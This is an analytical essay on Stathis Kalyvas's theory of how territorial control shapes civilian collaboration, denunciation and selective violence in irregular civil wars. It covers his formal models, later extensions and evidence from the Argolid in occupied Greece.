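# Territorial control and civilian collaboration in civil wars

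## What control and collaboration mean in a civil war

Civilians in a civil war often help whichever armed group rules where they live, and many switch when another group takes over. They pay the ruling group's taxes, feed its fighters, and sometimes tell it which of their neighbours work for the enemy. Scholars call all such help collaboration, whatever the motive. They disagree about how much of it comes from belief in a cause and how much from the wish to stay alive. In the most influential account, *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that control of territory produces collaboration, mainly because people want to survive.

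In *Concepts*, the book's first chapter, Kalyvas (2006) defined civil war as armed combat inside a recognised sovereign entity between parties who were under a common authority when the fighting began. The definition does not specify the parties' aims, so it includes most revolutions, anticolonial uprisings and resistance wars against foreign occupiers. It excludes riots, crime and small-scale banditry. The incumbent is the government or occupying power, with its allied militias, and the insurgent is the armed group that challenges it. These terms are deliberately neutral, whereas incumbents prefer to call their opponents bandits or terrorists. In 1942, for example, the German authorities in the occupied Soviet Union decided to replace "partisan" with "bandit" for "psychological reasons".

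Civil wars are common. In *Conflict trends*, Rustad (2026) counted 65 active conflicts in 35 countries in 2025, the most since 1946, and only eight of them were international. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025) that 74 million people live under the full control of armed groups and another 130 million live in areas that armed groups contest. The ICRC (2025) also found that about four in five of the groups that control or contest territory had done so for at least four years.

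### Wars without front lines

How much civilians matter to the outcome depends on how the two sides fight. Kalyvas and Balcells (2010), in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, sorted civil wars by the military means of each side. In a conventional civil war, such as Spain's in 1936–39, both sides have heavy weapons and meet across a front line. In some collapsed states, neither side has much of an army and lightly armed militias fight each other. Irregular wars, such as those in El Salvador, Peru and Nepal, arise when the state is much stronger than the rebels. The rebels would lose an open battle, so they work in small bands, raid, and hide among civilians.

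Irregular wars made up 54 percent of the civil wars that Kalyvas and Balcells counted between 1944 and 2004. The share was 66 percent during the Cold War and 26 percent after 1991, so a theory of irregular war covers only some civil wars. In *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) found that irregular wars last longer than other kinds of civil war and bring more violence against civilians. They attribute this partly to the rebels' weakness. A small group facing a strong army survives only while the people around it do not denounce its members by giving their names to the other side.

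When insurgents hide, soldiers cannot tell them from civilians, which Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, called the identification problem. Firepower is then of little use, because soldiers cannot find targets. An American officer on patrol in an Afghan village estimated that two in ten people there wanted to kill him, and he had to figure out which two. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam in 1966–68 made contact with the insurgents.

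The problem hurts incumbents more, because their soldiers wear uniforms and insurgents do not. But insurgents face it too, since any recruit, or any villager who sees them, may be an informer. Between 1942 and 1944, the French Resistance lost more people to betrayal by its own members than to German action.

Both sides therefore need what civilians know. Kalyvas (2012) briefly restated the theory in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, describing the relation as one of unequal information, in which villagers often know who belongs to which side and the armed groups want to find out. Silence counts as help because it protects whoever is hiding, so an armed group asks most people only for obedience and, above all, silence towards the enemy. It seeks active service from only a few. The Vietcong, the Communist insurgents in South Vietnam, were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators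 in a government-held hamlet.

People can withhold help from an armed group in several ways, some much more dangerous than others. They may dodge taxes, shirk or flee. They may inform on the group to its rival, which is private and usually done by one person. Or they may openly switch sides, sometimes as a whole village that sets up a militia. Kalyvas used "defection" only for active collaboration with the rival, so a farmer who hides his rice from the tax collector has not defected, though the collector may well treat him as if he had.

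### One ruler or two

Territorial control means how far an armed group can operate in a place and keep its rival out, by day and by night. In some districts the government's troops and officials move about safely at all hours. In others the insurgents shut them out completely, and the state can neither collect taxes nor draft young men. Where each side rules ground of its own in this way, Kalyvas spoke of segmented sovereignty. He called sovereignty fragmented where both sides partly rule the same ground. Much of the German-occupied Soviet Union was like this: a garrison held a district in name, and partisans came at night to raid and take reprisals. (His full model grades control more finely, on a scale of five zones.)

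A villager with one ruler knows whom he has to satisfy, but when there are two, pleasing one may give the other a reason to kill him. A village chief in Cameroon, in the ICRC's research of 2024–25, compared this situation to "running away from fire, running into water". The ICRC's *Daily life in contested territories*, which draws on interviews in Cameroon, Iraq and the Philippines, reports that the fear of being mistaken for an informer or an enemy often weighs on people as heavily as the violence itself. Some people respond by staying conspicuously neutral, and some families split up, with a few members staying behind to look after the land.

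### What people do and what they want

Hiep Hoa, a village in South Vietnam, had two such rulers. Kalyvas took the case from the memoir of Stuart Herrington, an American officer. A rice farmer there could easily end up at an antigovernment rally at midnight, playing the outraged and exploited peasant while a Communist propaganda cadre watched. The next morning he could send his children to the new government school and walk to the village office to vote while the government's hamlet chief watched. The local Vietcong would report that 90 percent of the villagers actively supported the revolution, and the village chief would report that more than 95 percent had voted, almost all for anti-Communist candidates.

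Both reports could be accurate about what the farmer did, but it was a mistake to treat his actions as a sign of what he wanted. "Popular support" can mean an attitude, such as preferring that one side win, or an act, such as attending a rally or hiding a fighter. The two tend to differ more in an irregular war, because people under threat have good reason to fake enthusiasm. Kalyvas pointed out that the same act fits opposite explanations, so partisans can choose the one they like. Rebel sympathizers attribute villagers' help to conviction when it goes to the rebels and to coercion when it goes to the government, while government sympathizers do the reverse.

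Motives can also have little to do with the war. One young man in Marseille joined the French Waffen-SS after he had gambled away his week's pay and his mother had threatened to send him to his father. In a separate article, Kalyvas argued that much of what people do in civil wars grows out of local and private conflicts, so even an act with large political consequences may reveal little about the actor's politics. Other people become involved gradually, and the side they end up on may not reflect their original sympathies. A Nicaraguan peasant who wanted no part in his country's war met some contra rebels in the forest by chance and gave them food. He became their courier, and two years later he was a full-time fighter.

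Direct evidence about attitudes is scarce. In December 1943 the Vichy authorities in France opened 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region that mentioned acts they classed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the Resistance and 142 sympathetic, which contradicted what observers had assumed about public opinion. The letters are imperfect evidence, since some writers may have guessed that officials were reading their mail.

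Acts can still be evidence of motives. A villager who hides a wounded fighter near an enemy garrison reveals more about his loyalties than one who claps at a compulsory rally, because he chose to take a risk. Every civil war has such people, but they seem to be few, and the debate over motives is mostly about the rest of the population. The political scientist Mark Lichbach, whom Kalyvas cited, put active and militant supporters at about 5 percent of the population.

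### Belief or survival

*On "Other War"*, a review of counterinsurgency work by the research institute RAND, found that theories of insurgency all agree that insurgents depend on the population's active support or at least its acquiescence, but disagree about how to obtain it.

One answer is that people side with the cause they believe in. A government that neglects or abuses its citizens loses them to the rebels, and it can win them back only by governing better. Soldiers call this the struggle for "hearts and minds", a phrase from the British campaign against Communist insurgents in Malaya. Joes, in *Recapturing the Essentials of Counterinsurgency*, quotes Field Marshal Sir Gerald Templer, who said that the shooting was only 25 percent of the trouble in Malaya and getting the people's support was the other 75. Belief can also follow class interest. *A Vanguard of Poor Peasants*, a study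 of the Vietnamese insurgents, describes how the Front built its ranks from poor farmers, usually turned away rich ones, and relied on the loyalty of the poor to survive.

The best argument for this answer is that popular support can lead to control, as it did in the Russian Civil War if the historian Vladimir Brovkin is right. He argued that an army of 100,000 could not have taken a territory of 40 million people in three months unless almost everyone had resented the previous administration.

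The rival answer is that people side with whoever can protect them or kill them. Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, questioned the doctrine of popular support in *Insurgency and Counterinsurgency* (1965). In *Rebellion and Authority* (1970), Leites and Wolf argued that people choose sides by weighing costs and benefits, and that successful rebels use discriminate force to make the population comply. David Galula, a French officer who had fought in Algeria, held a similar view. In his rules, as listed in Government Executive's *Five Rules of Counterinsurgency* (2007), the population's loyalty depends on which side is going to win, which threatens the most and which offers the most protection.

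Kalyvas belongs mainly in this camp, with qualifications that his critics sometimes overlook. He accepted that prewar preferences help to decide who controls what at the start, and that fear alone cannot sustain a ruler for long. But he argued that as a war goes on, control increasingly outweighs those preferences. Preferences and control combined in Mozambique, where the government had created new villages that the peasants loathed. Thousands joined the RENAMO insurgents to destroy the villages, but only after RENAMO had driven the army out of the area. Tanzanians disliked their own new villages just as much, but no armed group challenged the state there, and no insurgency followed.

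The Malaya case is disputed. *Bullets Not Ballots* (Hazelton 2021) re-examined five campaigns that advocates of good government often cite, including Malaya, and credited the governments' victories to force against civilians and deals with rival elites. This is evidence about how governments win, but it doesn't show why any particular villager helped them.

### When a village changes hands

Suppose insurgents have run a village for two years, and the army then drives them out and stays. If villagers act on their political beliefs, those who favoured the insurgents should keep helping them where they can, by reporting on patrols and giving the army as little as possible. The army can expect willing help from those who wanted it back, but would have to win over the rest with land, schools or fairer officials, which takes time. Two villages under the same garrison should behave differently if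 their politics differed before the war.

If the villagers act to survive, they should shift most of their help to the army once it has shown that it can stay, and shift it back if the army leaves. Hostile villages should do this as well as friendly ones. A garrison that withdraws to its barracks at dusk should get much less help, because the insurgents can still visit anyone who talked to it. Kalyvas added that long rule may later change what people want as well as what they do. His reasoning resembles an old principle of European religious politics, under which whole populations became Protestant or Catholic to match their prince.

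A change in behaviour is not enough to decide between the two answers. In Long An province in South Vietnam, many people liked the Communist movement before 1960 but would not help it openly while government officials were around. Helping became less risky as the officials disappeared. Belief can explain which side these people favoured, and control can explain when they could act on it, so the case is consistent with both answers.

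Villages that switch sides against their own known politics are more useful evidence. Roger Dupuy, a historian of the French Revolution, studied a July 1795 list in which the authorities of Ille-et-Vilaine, a department in western France, recorded the allegiance of its villages. The local balance of military power predicted allegiance better than the views the villages had expressed in 1789–92. When the counterrevolutionary rebels took over the countryside, the neutral villages and many staunchly republican ones sided with them. That is hard to explain by belief, just as it would be hard to explain by the desire to survive why a village kept hiding fighters from a permanent garrison, year after year, at the risk of its own destruction.

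## Kalyvas's model of control, denunciation and violence

In chapter 5 of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas explained why people help whichever side controls their area. In chapter 7, he added a small formal model of who informs on whom and used it to predict where armed groups will kill civilians. Its least expected prediction is that armed groups will kill few people suspected of helping the enemy where the two sides contest control most evenly.

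### Seven routes from control to collaboration

Territorial control produces collaboration most directly through coercion. A group that holds a village can punish people who work against it, so its opponents flee, keep quiet, change sides or die, and most of the others comply. In 1988 the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group in Peru, took the Ené Valley and posted fighters on the routes in and out, and the population joined the group. When the army began to retake the valley in 1991, the same peasants joined militias and fought the insurgents.

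When one side controls an area, it also shields people there from the other side, which makes helping it less dangerous. A former Vietcong described how the insurgents' work in Ban Long, a village in the Mekong Delta, depended on who held its larger neighbour, Vinh Kim. The insurgents could call meetings and recruit labour openly in Ban Long when they held Vinh Kim, but had to keep secrets and guard against traitors when the government held it.

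Collaboration also depends on the ruler's credibility. People prefer to side with the likely winner, and since most villagers know little about the war elsewhere, they judge by what they can see. A British military attaché toured the Peloponnese, in southern Greece, in February 1949, as government troops were clearing out Communist guerrillas. He found villagers surly and suspicious for the first few days after the troops arrived. Once they realised that the soldiers meant to stay this time, they began to cooperate, above all by giving information.

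A group in control can also provide benefits. The Vietcong carried out land reform in the places they controlled, which were not always the places where landlords exploited peasants most. Rents fell as Vietcong control rose, and peasants who lived near main roads and military posts paid much more. For the argument about hearts and minds, this suggests that a side has to control a place before the benefits it provides there can win people over.

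Once a group holds an area, it can also monitor the population by registering inhabitants, drawing up lists and watching for strangers. A 1942 German report from the occupied Soviet Union credited reliable mayors and local policemen with preventing new partisan bands from forming, partly because they registered and screened everyone who arrived.

Control also changes what people want, more slowly, in two ways. First, people under long rule hear only one side's account, and joining its forces becomes the normal thing for a young man to do. Kalyvas calls this "mechanical ascription", a term he took from Joseba Zulaika, who studied the Basque village of Itziar. In theory, Itziar's young men could choose between two armies in the Spanish Civil War, but in practice nearly all of them obeyed the one that was there. When the journalist Kevin Toolis repeatedly asked a family in Coalisland, Northern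 Ireland, why their relative Tony had joined the IRA, they could hardly make sense of the question. Second, once young men have joined, their relatives have a reason to help the same side.

The other slow route is what Kalyvas called self-reinforcing by-products. Guerrillas on the Philippine island of Leyte treated everyone in Tacloban, a town with a Japanese garrison, as pro-Japanese, so the residents had reason to fear the guerrillas whatever they thought of Japan. In a divided town in northern Spain, the Nationalists killed the local Republican leaders in the first days of the civil war and drafted the young men of both camps. The number of townspeople who skipped their Easter duties, a rough sign of Republican sympathies, fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937. Fear probably explains most of that drop, but the next generation to run the town was solidly Nationalist.

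These examples come from memoirs, histories and village studies, and most of them fit several routes at once. The peasants of the Ené Valley may have feared the army, welcomed its protection or decided that the Shining Path was losing. The refugee camps of South Vietnam are better evidence, because sympathy and behaviour there moved in opposite directions. The government forced peasants out of their villages and into camps on territory it held. Many came to sympathise with the Vietcong as a result, and Vietcong cadres came to the camps with them. Yet the camps never became a security problem, most refugees cooperated with the authorities, and the Vietcong sometimes bombed the camps. Changed sympathies cannot explain the refugees' cooperation, though the case does not show whether fear, protection or surveillance mattered most.

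Kalyvas's first proposition is therefore that the more control a group has, the more people collaborate with it and the fewer defect to its rival.

### The five zones

An armed group with a garrison in every village would have little need to kill anyone, but hardly any group can manage this. In one part of the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans had fewer than 1,700 men to secure 43,000 square miles and over 1,500 settlements, and only 300 of these men had orders to go after the partisans. Most groups therefore hold some places firmly, others loosely, and others only while a patrol is there.

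Kalyvas divided this range into five zones. In zone 1 the incumbent has full control, and in zone 5 the insurgents do. The incumbent mainly controls zone 2 and the insurgents mainly control zone 4, but the weaker side can still reach people in both zones. In zone 3 the two sides are equally strong. A village can move from one zone to another as troops come and go.

### When defection pays

The model begins with a villager who is thinking of helping the side that does not rule his village. Let *i* be what he gains if he gets away with it, whether that is money, promotion or the satisfaction of serving a cause. Let *u* be what he loses if the ruling group catches him, which may be his life, and let *p* be the chance that it does. Defection does not pay when

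*pu* > (1 − *p*)*i*

The left side is the expected loss and the right side is the expected gain. Kalyvas put no numbers into this rule, but suppose that *i* is 10 and *u* is 100. If the villager has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, his expected gain is 9.5 and his expected loss is 5, so he defects. At 20 percent, his expected gain is 8 and his expected loss is 20, so he doesn't. The two sides are equal when the risk is *i*/(*i* + *u*), or 10/110, so he defects only if the risk is below about 9 percent.

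Belief enters this rule through *i*, which is higher for a person who cares about the cause. If *i* is 50, he will accept a risk of up to 33 percent. A martyr, who values the cause above his life, will accept more than 50 percent. The stronger a person's belief, the less a ruler's control has to weaken before he defects. Under full control, *p* is so high that only martyrs defect. In zones 2 and 4, the highly committed also defect, and in zone 3, many ordinary people help both sides.

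### The denunciation game

An armed group with full control can find most defectors itself, through its police and records. Where its control is incomplete, it needs someone to name them. Names allow selective violence, which targets individuals for what the group believes they have done. If the group wants to punish defectors but has no names, it can only use indiscriminate violence, which targets people for where they live or what group they belong to. Kalyvas argued that indiscriminate violence usually backfires because people who obey are no safer than people who don't.

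Denouncers have many different motives, and the model does not assume any particular one. For example, the Germans burned down the Norwegian village of Telavaag after a correct tip that British agents were passing through it. The tip came from a woman who had not received her share of the coffee and other goods that the agents brought in.

The model does consider the danger of denouncing. It is hard to inform in secret in a small community. In one Greek village that Kalyvas studied, a hooded informer came with the Germans to point out members of the resistance, and so many of the assembled villagers recognised him that he had to take off the hood. A victim's relatives naturally want revenge. Most people are unwilling to kill with their own hands, but in a civil war they can instead denounce the denouncer to the other side, which Kalyvas called counterdenunciation. This works only if the family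 can reach the rival group and the rival group can strike.

He modeled this as a game between two villagers, A and B, who support opposite sides. Each can inform only the group he supports and must decide whether to denounce the other. If A denounces B, A's group kills B with probability pA, and A gains x, the satisfaction of being rid of a local rival. B's family may then retaliate through B's group, with probability qB, in which case A loses y, his own life. If B denounces A, the same applies, with pB and qA in place of pA and qB.

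| What the villagers do | A's payoff |
|---|---|
| Only A denounces | pA(x − qB·y) |
| Only B denounces | pB(qA·x − y) |
| Both denounce | the sum of the two payoffs above |
| Neither denounces | 0 |

B's payoffs are the mirror image. (The book prints pA where the second line should have pB, apparently by mistake, since the results that Kalyvas listed follow from pB.)

Since the payoff when both denounce is a sum, A's best choice does not depend on what B does. Denouncing adds pA(x − qB·y) to A's payoff in either case, so A benefits from it when qB, the chance of retaliation, is below x/y. Kalyvas set x at 33 and y at 100, values he called reasonable but did not claim to have measured. With these values, a villager denounces only if the chance of retaliation is below 0.33. The gain of 33 exceeds the expected loss of 10 when the chance is 0.1, but not the expected loss of 50 when it is 0.5.

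The game has four possible equilibria, meaning pairs of choices that neither villager would want to change on his own:

- Both denounce if both risks of retaliation are below x/y.
- Neither denounces if both risks are above it.
- Only A denounces if A's risk is below it and B's is above.
- Only B denounces if B's risk is below it and A's is above.

Which of these occurs depends on control, because the more control A's group has, the harder it is for B's family to get revenge. Suppose A supports the incumbent. In zones 1 and 2 he can denounce B fairly safely, while B keeps quiet because A's family could easily have him killed in return. In zones 4 and 5 B denounces and A keeps quiet. In zone 3 each group is strong enough to avenge its supporters but too weak to protect them, so both villagers keep quiet. Kalyvas compared this to a nuclear stand-off between states that could destroy each other.

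This silence requires both parity and a chance of retaliation higher than x/y, which Kalyvas assumed in a footnote. If the chance were 0.2, each villager would weigh a gain of 33 against an expected loss of 20, both would denounce, and the most contested villages could be the bloodiest. Strong hatred would have the same effect. If x were 70, both would denounce even if the chance of retaliation were 0.6. Evidence is therefore needed to tell whether contested villages are really quiet, and Kalyvas first looked for it in southern Greece.

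### What the armed group does with the names

After someone is denounced, the armed group must decide whether to kill them. Kalyvas assumed that it does so when the benefit of violence to the group, *b*, exceeds the drawback, *v*. The benefit is that violence removes some defectors and, more importantly, deters others from defecting. The drawback is that it may drive people to the rival, especially if the rival is nearby and obedience no longer seems to keep anyone safe.

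In zone 1 people can denounce safely, but the insurgents are absent and almost nobody is helping them. The incumbent can therefore assume that most denunciations are false. It ignores them, and people stop making them after a few attempts. In zone 2 there are real defectors and villagers are willing to name them, so the incumbent has both a reason to kill and the information to do it selectively. It will kill some innocent people, but Kalyvas argued that the killings still deter defection as long as the population believes that the incumbent is choosing its victims.

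Zone 3 has the most defectors, but no one denounces them. A group that killed indiscriminately there would push people towards a rival that is already in the village, so violence would harm the group more than it helped. Zones 4 and 5 are like zones 2 and 1, with the two groups' positions reversed.

| Zone | Who controls it | Who helps the other side | Who kills selectively | Who might kill indiscriminately |
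|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incumbent, fully | Almost nobody | Nobody | Insurgents |
| 2 | Incumbent, mostly | The highly committed | Incumbent | Insurgents, less often than in zone 1 |
| 3 | Both, equally | Many people help both sides | Nobody | Neither side, in most cases |
| 4 | Insurgents, mostly | The highly committed | Insurgents | Incumbent, less often than in zone 5 |
| 5 | Insurgents, fully | Almost nobody | Nobody | Incumbent |

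Kalyvas restated these predictions as four hypotheses, numbered from 2 because the first proposition concerns collaboration:

- Hypothesis 2: The more control a group has, the less likely it is to use violence of either kind. The incumbent should not kill in zone 1, nor the insurgents in zone 5.
- Hypothesis 3: The less control a group has, the less likely it is to use selective violence, and the more likely that any violence it does use is indiscriminate.
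- Hypothesis 4: Where control is divided, the stronger side does most of the killing: the incumbent in zone 2 and the insurgents in zone 4.
- Hypothesis 5: In zone 3 neither side is likely to use selective violence.

Read literally, hypothesis 2 conflicts with the last two hypotheses. It implies that the incumbent kills less in zone 2 than in zone 3, where the incumbent has less control, while the last two imply that it kills more in zone 2. Kalyvas concluded from hypothesis 2 only that a group with full control does not kill, and this narrower reading is consistent with the rest of the model.

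The hypotheses are about killing. A group with full control may still imprison people and punish ordinary criminals, so zones 1 and 5 can be harsh places to live even if few people are killed there.

Hypothesis 5 contradicts several well-known ideas. The philosopher Hannah Arendt's view of violence, as Kalyvas read it, implies that violence should be greatest where power is most in danger. The security dilemma implies a similar pattern, because where both sides are vulnerable, each mistakes the other's precautions for an attack and strikes first. Kalyvas himself had started from the idea that armed groups are most violent where they are most vulnerable, but he reached a different conclusion from his model. Violence in a conventional war happens at the front line, but he predicted that the nearest equivalent in an irregular war would be fairly peaceful for civilians.

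If Kalyvas is right, a long war need not be very deadly. In a stalemate, where control rarely shifts, relatively few civilians should die. Wars where villages keep changing hands should be much deadlier, because each shift can turn a quiet place into a zone 2 or 4.

### What the model assumes

The model has only two sides. Many civil wars have more, but Kalyvas replied that they are rarely all active in the same village, and that where they are, alliances tend to reduce the contest to two.

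The model also takes the initial distribution of control as given. Kalyvas argued that control depends mostly on troops and terrain, with incumbents usually holding towns and insurgents usually holding mountains, whatever the people there think. He used Nicaragua to compare the same movement in both roles. As insurgents in the 1970s, the Sandinistas had support in the mountains while the government held the towns. After they took power, they held the towns, and many of the same mountain areas went over to the contras, who were fighting them. This is good evidence that a movement's position matters as well as its ideas. But the Sandinistas' policies in government could also have turned the mountain peasants against them, and whether control is the cause remains in dispute.

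Another assumption is that armed groups need local civilians to tell them who the enemy is, but sometimes they already know. When the Spanish Civil War broke out in July 1936, the Civil Guard and local right-wingers in the town of Fuenmayor dragged thirty labour leaders to the cemetery and shot them. Everyone knew who the labour leaders were, so the killers needed no informers. Informers can also be unnecessary in ethnic wars where people's identities are plain to see and the stronger side kills or expels the other group. Kalyvas argued that his model applies again once a group allows its ethnic rivals to surrender and work for it, because ethnicity then no longer shows which side a person is helping.

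The model's least plausible assumption is that people expect control to last. A villager in zone 2 might face a 10 percent risk of retaliation today but think there is a 30 percent chance that the insurgents will take over, which would raise the risk to 90 percent. His overall risk is then 34 percent, just above Kalyvas's threshold, so under the model he would not denounce anyone. A fairly modest doubt that control will last is therefore enough to stop the denunciations on which the killing in zone 2 depends.

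Kalyvas answered that people underestimate how long civil wars last and how often control shifts, especially early on. Former rebels in the Philippines and Kenya recalled that most people had expected their uprisings to be short. He also thought that villagers cut off from outside news judge the future by what they see around them. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with his own evidence on credibility. The Greek villagers of 1949 withheld information until they were sure the army would stay, so they were clearly thinking about the future.

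Kalyvas acknowledged other simplifications in the model. It assumes that people judge risks well, although psychologists have found that they often don't, and it leaves out anger, which can make a bereaved family ignore the danger. It also assumes that armed groups care mainly about stopping defection, and not about the goodwill they will need if they win.

### Later formal versions

Other scholars have since changed the model's assumptions to test which results still hold. *Three two tango* (2011) extended it to three groups of unequal strength, based on Israel and two rival Palestinian factions. In the computer simulation, the strongest group used selective violence mainly where the weaker groups were in control, the opposite of what Kalyvas had predicted for two sides. Areas of parity still had little selective violence, most of it committed by the strongest group. A group that is much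 better at gathering information may not need to control a place to find people there. Hypothesis 4 therefore depends partly on the number of sides and how unequal they are, while hypothesis 5 seems to hold more generally.

Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, wrote a much more compact version. They left out the game between villagers and assumed that the chance of catching the right person equals the group's level of control, on a scale from 0 to 1. A civilian who defects safely gains *r*, and one who is killed for defecting loses 1. The group loses *s* from each successful defection, and a further *c* if it kills an innocent person.

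The civilian defects only if the group's control is at most *r*/(1 + *r*), which is Kalyvas's defection rule with *u* set at 1. The group kills suspects only if its control is above *c*/(*s* + *c*), and otherwise lets them go because it would make too many mistakes. Killing therefore happens only between these two points. If *s* is 0.3, *c* is 0.4 and *r* is 3, the group kills when its control is between about 0.57 and 0.75. Kikuta and colleagues noted that applying the same reasoning to the rival group reproduces Kalyvas's five zones.

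That match depends on how much defectors value defecting. In this version, a group that controls more than half of a place will find defectors there only if *r* is greater than 1, meaning they value defecting above their own lives. If *r* is lower, killing happens only where the group is the weaker side. Kalyvas's own version is less strict because it ties the risk of getting caught less closely to control, but he too expected only highly committed people to defect in zones 2 and 4. In both versions, the true defectors whom a dominant group kills are a small minority who act on conviction, while many more people stay quiet but would defect if the risk were lower.

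Kikuta and colleagues then dropped the assumption that control is given and let the two groups bargain over it. Such bargains are common. In Africa between 2019 and 2023, 34 percent of the territorial transfers recorded in ACLED, a database of armed conflict, were nonviolent. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, a government militia ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes at night, under an informal understanding that both sides kept as long as it suited them.

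In the extended model, a group that faces a rival of similar strength can either fight for full control or share control and kill defectors. It shares when killing defectors seems more likely to succeed than battle. Divided control and selective killing will then often occur together, partly because both are more likely where killing works well. Comparing villages by their level of control would therefore overstate how much violence the control itself causes. Kikuta and colleagues applied this criticism to Kalyvas's statistical results, and predicted that the estimated effect would shrink towards zero if researchers could measure and account for how well killing works in each place.

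## The Argolid in Greece, 1943–44

Kalyvas first tested his model in the Argolid, a farming region in southern Greece that had its own civil war under German occupation. Its villagers shared an ethnic background and lived in much the same way, so neither ethnicity nor wealth could easily explain why some villages had many killings and others few.

Germany, Italy and Bulgaria divided Greece among themselves in 1941. Famine and mass reprisals followed, and a large resistance movement grew. The Communist Party led this movement, the National Liberation Front (EAM). EAM's armed wing, ELAS, attacked the Germans. It also fought the Security Battalions, Greek militias that collaborated with the Germans, as Voglis and Nioutsikos recount in *The Greek Historiography of the 1940s. A Reassessment* (2017). In the Argolid, ELAS was the insurgent, and the Germans and the militias together were the incumbent.

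The local war lasted from September 1943 until the Germans left a year later. Kalyvas described it in a Greek article, *Μορφές, Διαστάσεις και Πρακτικές της Βίας στον Eμφύλιο*, which appeared on his website in 2017. Both sides recruited locally, and in many places the left killed first. Sometimes whole villages joined the militias, whatever their politics had been before the war. Kalyvas thought that few of these recruits acted from ideology or for personal gain. Some joined under pressure, and he argued that EAM's actions were essential to understanding the recruits' choice.

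In the spring and summer of 1944, the Germans and the militias swept the hills to encircle the guerrillas, who usually slipped away and returned once the troops had gone. The villagers were much worse off, because the occupiers announced that they would shoot anyone they caught outside a village as a guerrilla, while the guerrillas threatened to execute for treason anyone who stayed inside.

The occupiers also raided villages to arrest particular suspects, often because other villagers had asked them to. In a description of the town of Argos in June 1944, one man goes to the Gestapo to report that the partisans have taken his relatives, and another reports that they have burned down his house. The partisans also depended on local people for names. A member of one of their village committees recalled that the committees directed the partisans, so if there were arrests, "this meant that we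 were the denouncers".

### Counting the dead

Kalyvas spent ten months in the region and interviewed about 200 people of all political views, including killers, victims and people who had been both. He checked their accounts against local court files, unpublished memoirs, and Greek and foreign archives. He covered 57 villages, including all those in the district of Argos and most of those in neighbouring Nafplia, because studying only one village on the plain or in the mountains would have given him a completely wrong idea of the war.

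He counted only killings of civilians, which are easier to establish than beatings, rapes or threats. He defined a civilian as anyone who did not serve more or less permanently in an armed organisation. A killing based on a false denunciation still counted as selective, because the killers had singled out the victim.

Kalyvas also placed each village in one of the five zones for several successive periods, because control kept shifting. Coding control reliably is harder than counting deaths because control leaves fewer records, and people who remember a bloody year in their village may remember the village as contested because of the violence.

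His provisional figures, sorted by terrain, show where people died:

| Terrain | Killed by the left | Killed by the occupiers and militias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central plain | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Edges of the plain | 37 | 61 | 98 |
| Eastern hills | 131 | 165 | 296 |
| Western hills | 127 | 28 | 155 |
| Mountains | 65 | 38 | 103 |
| All | 368 | 306 | 674 |

Two-thirds of the dead came from the hills. If terrain is a rough guide to control, with incumbents strongest on the plain and insurgents in the mountains, this fits both the prediction that a side in full control kills few people and the idea, which Kalyvas rejected, that violence peaks where control is evenly contested. The hills would have included evenly contested villages as well as villages where one side was stronger but not in full control, and the table cannot show which were the bloodiest. It also combines selective and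 indiscriminate killings, and it counts deaths without giving the population of each area.

*How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2007) reports that the Germans and militiamen killed 353 people in the Argolid and the rebels killed 372. Together, these deaths amounted to 1.6 percent of the rural population of 45,140 in one year.

### How well the model did

To separate the effect of territorial control from that of old quarrels, Kalyvas compared villages by zone in *Empirics II*, the ninth chapter of his book. He found the results "broadly supportive" of his model, which expects selective killings mainly in zones 2 and 4, where one side dominates without full control, and few under parity or full control. He also found that villages whose inhabitants had often taken each other to court before the war were not the ones with the most killings. Old quarrels may explain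 whom people denounced, but they do not seem to explain where denunciation led to many deaths.

In some villages the model predicted killings that did not happen. Kalyvas argued that when villagers had refrained from denouncing their neighbours at a dangerous moment, those neighbours felt obliged to return the favour later, even when they could have denounced someone safely. Other villages had more killings than the model predicted, which he attributed to the desire for revenge.

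Both explanations are plausible, but he proposed them after seeing which villages did not fit. One accounts for less violence than the theory predicts and the other for more, so almost any result could fit the theory. Both explanations therefore need to be tested on other data. His observation about revenge supports the model better. Most people who took revenge did so when retaliation was unlikely, so even angry people seem to have considered the risk.

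The theory of selective violence also applies to only about half of the deaths. Kalyvas and Kocher classed 68.5 percent of the occupiers' killings as indiscriminate, compared with 31.4 percent of the rebels'. The occupiers therefore committed about 110 selective killings and the rebels 255. One would expect this difference if the rebels knew more about the villagers, and they did recruit more successfully in the area. But because most of the occupiers' killings were indiscriminate, obedience gave people only limited protection from the Germans.

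### Was it safer to stay at home?

Kalyvas and Kocher used the Argolid case and data from Vietnam to show that staying at home during a civil war may not be safer than fighting. Social scientists usually assume that rebels find it hard to recruit because self-interested people free ride, meaning they let others do the fighting. If a rebellion succeeds, everyone who wanted it benefits, but only those who took part have risked their lives. Kalyvas and Kocher objected that this reasoning holds only if staying at home is safer.

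About 90 percent of the civilian dead were men aged 18 to 45. Kalyvas and Kocher assumed that such men made up 30 percent of the population, and compared their death rate with that of local fighters:

| Group | Estimated number | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian men of military age | 13,542 | 653 | 4.82% |
| Rebels | 500 | 20 | 4.00% |
| Militiamen | 300 | 14 | 4.67% |
| All fighters | 800 | 34 | 4.25% |

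Of the 653 civilians killed, the occupiers killed 318 and the rebels killed 335. Kalyvas and Kocher printed 353 for the rebels' victims, but this must be a slip, because their own percentage for these victims, 2.47, matches 335. That figure is also 90 percent of the 372 people the rebels killed. With 353, the overall rate of civilian deaths would be 4.95 percent.

They concluded that it was "safer to be a combatant than a civilian". The figures are too uncertain to support this conclusion. If there were 700 fighters instead of 800, their death rate would be 4.86 percent, slightly above the civilians'. Five more deaths among the 800 would also raise the rate above the civilians'. The gap would also disappear if men of military age made up 34 percent of the population instead of 30.

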